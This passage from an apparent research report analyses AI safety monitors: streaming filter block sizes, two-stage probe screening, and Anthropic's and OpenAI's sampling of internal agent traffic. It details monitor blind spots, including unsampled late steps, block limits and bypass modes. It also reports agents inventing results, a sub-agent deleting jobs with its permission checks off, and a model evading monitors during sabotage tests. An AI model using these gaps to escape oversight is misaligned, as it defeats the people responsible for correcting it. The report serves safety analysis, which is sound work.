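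Leaving out tool results seems particularly harmful to monitoring. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into 416 runs by medical agents and tested six judges. Supplying the patient-record system's responses raised the judges' score for telling faulty runs from correct ones by 0.39. The score reached 0.75 with full information. Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced the detection of wrongly reported clinical values by 0.18. A summary that follows the agent's account of events but omits what the tools returned would therefore keep the less useful information.

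Even an accurate summary can obscure why the facts matter. For the violation that involves several payments, Yang and colleagues' ledger lists the payments in neutral terms without a verdict, and the second model sometimes found nothing wrong with them. The neutral wording did avoid the refusals that occurred when Claude Haiku 4.5 was used as a single-pass monitor. It had refused to assess any of these runs shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently mistaking the request for one to help with the crime.

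Cutting the record short is worse than summarising it. When Qi and colleagues replaced TrajDebug's detailed and brief views with simple truncation, its average accuracy on the two new datasets fell from 39% to 18%. A single prompt to the same model, with the same kind of truncation, scored 30%, so TrajDebug's more elaborate procedure did worse than a simple one when it lacked the distant context it needed.

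### Where mistakes begin and where misconduct may begin

If agents usually went wrong early, a monitor could concentrate on the start of the run and avoid most of these difficulties. Some evidence suggests that ordinary errors do come early. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances or following a chain of clues. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Rahman and colleagues found that errors also tended to persist in more realistic work, where agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

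The pattern depends on the task, though. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, agents that had to search for information often made their first error at step 1. First errors came later in customer-service conversations, where agents often broke a policy or misread a new request. Qi and colleagues found that critical errors in customer-service and programming runs often fell in the middle or later part, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information before making any decisive choice. Breaking a policy is more like misconduct than formatting a search badly is, and in these data it tends to happen later.

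Ordinary first errors also come early for a purely statistical reason. When errors are common, few runs last long without one, so the first error comes early even if no step is harder than any other. This effect almost disappears for rare events. The table shows where onsets would fall in 200-step runs if every step were equally likely to go wrong, counting only the runs that do go wrong.

| Chance of going wrong at each step | Onset in the first 50 steps | Onset in the last 50 steps |
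| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 92% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 23% |

A 50-step depth limit would miss 8% of onsets in the first row and 73% in the last. Mittal's agents completed a step correctly only 61% of the time on average, an error rate far above even the first row's. Serious misconduct is presumably much rarer, so its onsets would be spread far more evenly over the run even if it were equally likely to begin at every step.

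That chance probably does change. An agent can misread its instructions at step 1, but it has no reason to search for another password until a login fails, or to delete someone's experiment until the disk is full. It may also need time to find data or credentials it could use to do damage. An agent usually invents a result only after trying and failing to get a real one. All of this would make misconduct happen later, though a malicious request from the user or an instruction planted in the first file would make it happen earlier.

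Early mistakes could still serve as warnings. A failing agent may be more likely to cut corners or falsely claim success, so a monitor might reasonably read the rest of a run more closely after an early error. The absence of an early error wouldn't justify clearing a run, because the obstacle that triggers misconduct may come later.

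## What deployed monitors are documented to read

Commercial filters for chatbot text read answers to the end, so they don't stop before harmful content that starts late. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the content filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails all check an answer in blocks as the model writes it, and they keep checking even when the first blocks look fine. They differ in how much text each check covers and in whether the user sees that text before it is checked.

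### Streaming filters

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers add to their chatbots. As of December 2026, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists a default block of 200 tokens, and each check after the first also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous block. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes five checks, which read 1,200 tokens in total. NVIDIA's low-latency example uses 50-token blocks with a 20-token overlap, so the same answer takes 20 checks and 1,380 tokens.

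By default, the user receives each block before the filter checks it. If an answer turns harmful at token 650, the filter can't catch it until it checks tokens 601 to 800, and by then the user has received 151 harmful tokens. A developer can have the filter check each block first, so that the user never sees a block that fails, but the text then arrives more slowly.

By default, Amazon and Microsoft scan text before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (April 2026 edition for Amazon's European cloud) describes a filter that holds back one or more chunks of text until it has scanned them. Microsoft's *Content streaming* (as of April 2026) describes the same process and adds that it repeats until the stream ends.

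| Filter and date of documentation | Block size | Overlap | Default order | Reads to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeMo Guardrails, December 2026 | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | Shows, then checks | Yes, unless it finds a violation |
| Bedrock Guardrails, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Checks, then shows | Yes, unless it finds a violation |
| Azure OpenAI, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Checks, then shows | Yes, unless it finds a violation |

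AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a draft from January, sets the default monitoring interval for agents built on Bedrock at 50 characters, or roughly ten tokens.

Both companies also offer a faster mode that shows the text at once and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In its example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter ends the stream with a verdict on characters 65 to 1,056. By then the user has received nearly 1,000 characters of the answer. When Microsoft (2023) introduced this mode, customers had to apply for approval to use it. By April 2026 any customer could switch it on.

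Under NVIDIA's defaults, the monitor reads every block of the answer, but each check covers at most 250 tokens. The monitor will therefore miss two passages that are harmful only in combination if they are 300 tokens apart. A developer can also switch the check off by accident. In streaming mode, the toolkit runs only the first action in each rule the developer has written. If another action comes before the safety check, the toolkit runs that one instead and can't detect the mistake, so the whole answer goes out unchecked.

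For agents, what a monitor reads depends on which kinds of step the developer selects. Microsoft's agent guardrails, still in preview in June 2026, can check the user's request, each tool call, each tool result and the final answer. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent's filter for violent content checks the request and the final answer but no tool calls or results. In the online-shop example, a monitor with those settings would read the request to fix a test and the closing report at step 10, but skip everything in between, including both unsafe steps.

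### Two-stage screening

In the StepShield tests, HybridGuard put a lightweight filter in front of a better monitor. Some developers do much the same with live traffic. They call the more compute-intensive monitor only when the lightweight one's score is high enough, so a low first score in effect clears the traffic.

If the first stage sends 900 of 1,000 unsafe cases to the more expensive second stage, and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system catches 810, or 81%. Of the 190 missed cases, the second stage read and misjudged 90 and never read the other 100.

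The 81% may not hold if the two rates come from separate tests. Suppose each monitor catches 900 of the 1,000. The two-stage system catches 900 if both monitors miss the same 100, but only 800 if they miss none of the same ones. So having different blind spots is a disadvantage when both monitors have to agree, though it would be an advantage if either could raise the alarm.

If a cheap monitor costs a fraction c as much as an expensive one and escalates a share e of the traffic to it, the two together cost c + e times as much as running the expensive monitor on everything.

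*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this kind that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula, the system used 43% of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. The system used 5.4 times less compute than Anthropic's earlier single classifier, but much of that saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which alone gave a threefold reduction.

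The production version replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the chatbot has already computed and so adds almost no computation. Anthropic tried it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe cleared about 94.5% of the traffic and escalated the rest to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated cases. It used about 40 times less computation than the single classifier. The second stage accounts for nearly all of the remaining computation, so halving the escalations would nearly halve the total, which gives any developer a standing reason to clear more traffic with the probe alone.

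Clearing an answer this way is less risky than clearing an agent's run early, because the probe keeps scoring until the answer ends. The system can still escalate at token 500 after a low score at token 100.

Cunningham and colleagues also train the probe to handle exchanges that turn harmful late. In training, they give almost no weight to the parts of a harmful exchange where the probe detects no harm. Labels apply to whole exchanges, so if two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the opening. With the reduced weight, the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its estimate when the harm begins.

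Most of the evidence on detection comes from people Anthropic paid to attack the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that robustness improved is therefore much weaker than the evidence that cost fell.

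This figure is also not a missed-detection rate, because it counts attack strategies per attempt rather than harmful answers that got through. At a threshold that refuses 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on a fixed set of about 7,000 attack exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues note that this rate may be too low, since it counts a flag at any point in the answer as a successful defence. For the first stage of the earlier version, they chose a threshold that flagged "the vast majority" of internal attack examples, which is too vague to use in the calculation.

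*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system that uses a probe to screen prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper threshold. Only prompts that score in between go to a language model. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

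The next table shows the share of attacks that three monitors miss when each works alone: a simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes' thresholds here differ from those in the two-stage system.

| Attacks | Averaging probe missed | Selected probe missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
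| In very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Rewritten as a story | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The long prompts contain a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories, and can reach about a million tokens. A few suspicious words barely change an average score over that much text. The selected probe takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. As with the streaming monitors that count harmful tokens, the drawback is false alarms on long texts. One related probe caught all the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

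Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though with wide uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues also report a setting that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which must involve sending far fewer prompts, perhaps 2%. But "error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A two-stage system can do well on that measure by preventing false alarms, so the result doesn't establish how many attacks the probe passes as safe. The multi-turn results are the most worrying, because the probe missed nearly twice as many of those attacks as Flash did, and any it confidently scores as safe would never be sent to Flash.

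Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts. They did not examine whether a monitor could flag a run partway through, so their miss rates can't be applied to agents.

### How much internal agent activity the developers monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they monitor agents inside the company, where a model may have access to valuable code and computers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the model's written reasoning, among the company's internal protections. As described, the monitor reads every step of every session, with no sampling or depth limit. For outside customers, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant compute. The overview doesn't explain how the monitor handles a trajectory too long to read in one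 pass. If it relies on a running summary, for example, it could lose an early clue even though it had covered the full trajectory.

Anthropic uses two monitors to review samples of its internal traffic after the fact, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is that lists the sampling rates. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, while the other also reads the prompt. The Risk Report, Anthropic's second, came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

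| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

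This resembles the rule of reading all high-stakes actions and sampling the rest, except that the monitor with the fuller view reads only a quarter of the high-stakes actions. The approach also depends on sorting the traffic correctly in advance. rud.is points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the kind of traffic covered by the 0.2% row.

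The share of sessions a monitor reads from can be much higher than the share of calls it reads. If a session contains 20 impactful tool calls and the monitor independently samples each with a probability of 25%, it will read at least one call in 99.7% of such sessions. A developer could then truthfully claim to monitor nearly every session, even though the monitor skips about three quarters of those calls.

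These odds improve most for early steps in a session, because an agent usually sends the model the record so far with every new call. A monitor that samples a late call may therefore see the earlier steps too. This probably explains why, according to rud.is, about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the second monitor at some point. If each prompt contains the whole record, an unsafe call followed by ten other impactful calls has a 96% chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) of appearing in something the monitor reads. For the last call of the session, the chance is 25%. On traffic sampled at 0.2%, an unsafe step has an 18% chance if 100 calls follow it and a 0.2% chance if none do.

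So sampling by call can cover the end of a session least, even though nobody has set a depth limit. Sampling whole sessions after they finish would give every step the same chance of being sampled.

Some misuse is visible only across sessions. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to connect requests that each look harmless. It has caught several attacks made through customers' stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

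People read very little of this. At Anthropic, a further automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. Because these were flagged as suspicious by the automated stages, finding all 50 harmless would not put an upper bound on the share of unsafe runs. Neither the rud.is summary nor OpenAI's overview gives the time between an agent's action and its review, and the overview also gives no figure for human review.

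Anthropic's coverage has probably grown since July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, online by September 2026, reports that the company has extended this after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. That could mean that the monitor samples a little of most kinds of use or that it reads most sessions in full.

### Why the reports can't count their own misses

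A developer can count its alarms and false alarms, but not the unsafe runs that raised no alarm, because those look the same as safe runs in its records.

In one incident in Anthropic's report, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, and it might not have noticed if the sub-agent had copied data instead. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

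A monitor's record can also be free of flags because the monitor wasn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors went through without the classifiers that block biological-weapons content. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so for eleven months there were no flags to review. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. That classifier flagged 62 transcripts outside authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the second classifier also misses some cases.

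Even with complete coverage, the number of flags alone can't show whether a model misbehaves less or its misbehaviour is harder to detect. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and its other tests support that. But it also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

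Staged tests can reveal some misses because the researchers know what they told the model to do, as in OpenAI's sabotage tests. Outsiders can also look for weaknesses by attacking the monitoring directly. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this at Anthropic for three weeks in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The public version of the Risk Report acknowledges that monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic omits the details to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is sensible, since a future model could learn from them, but it prevents outsiders from judging how large the gaps are.
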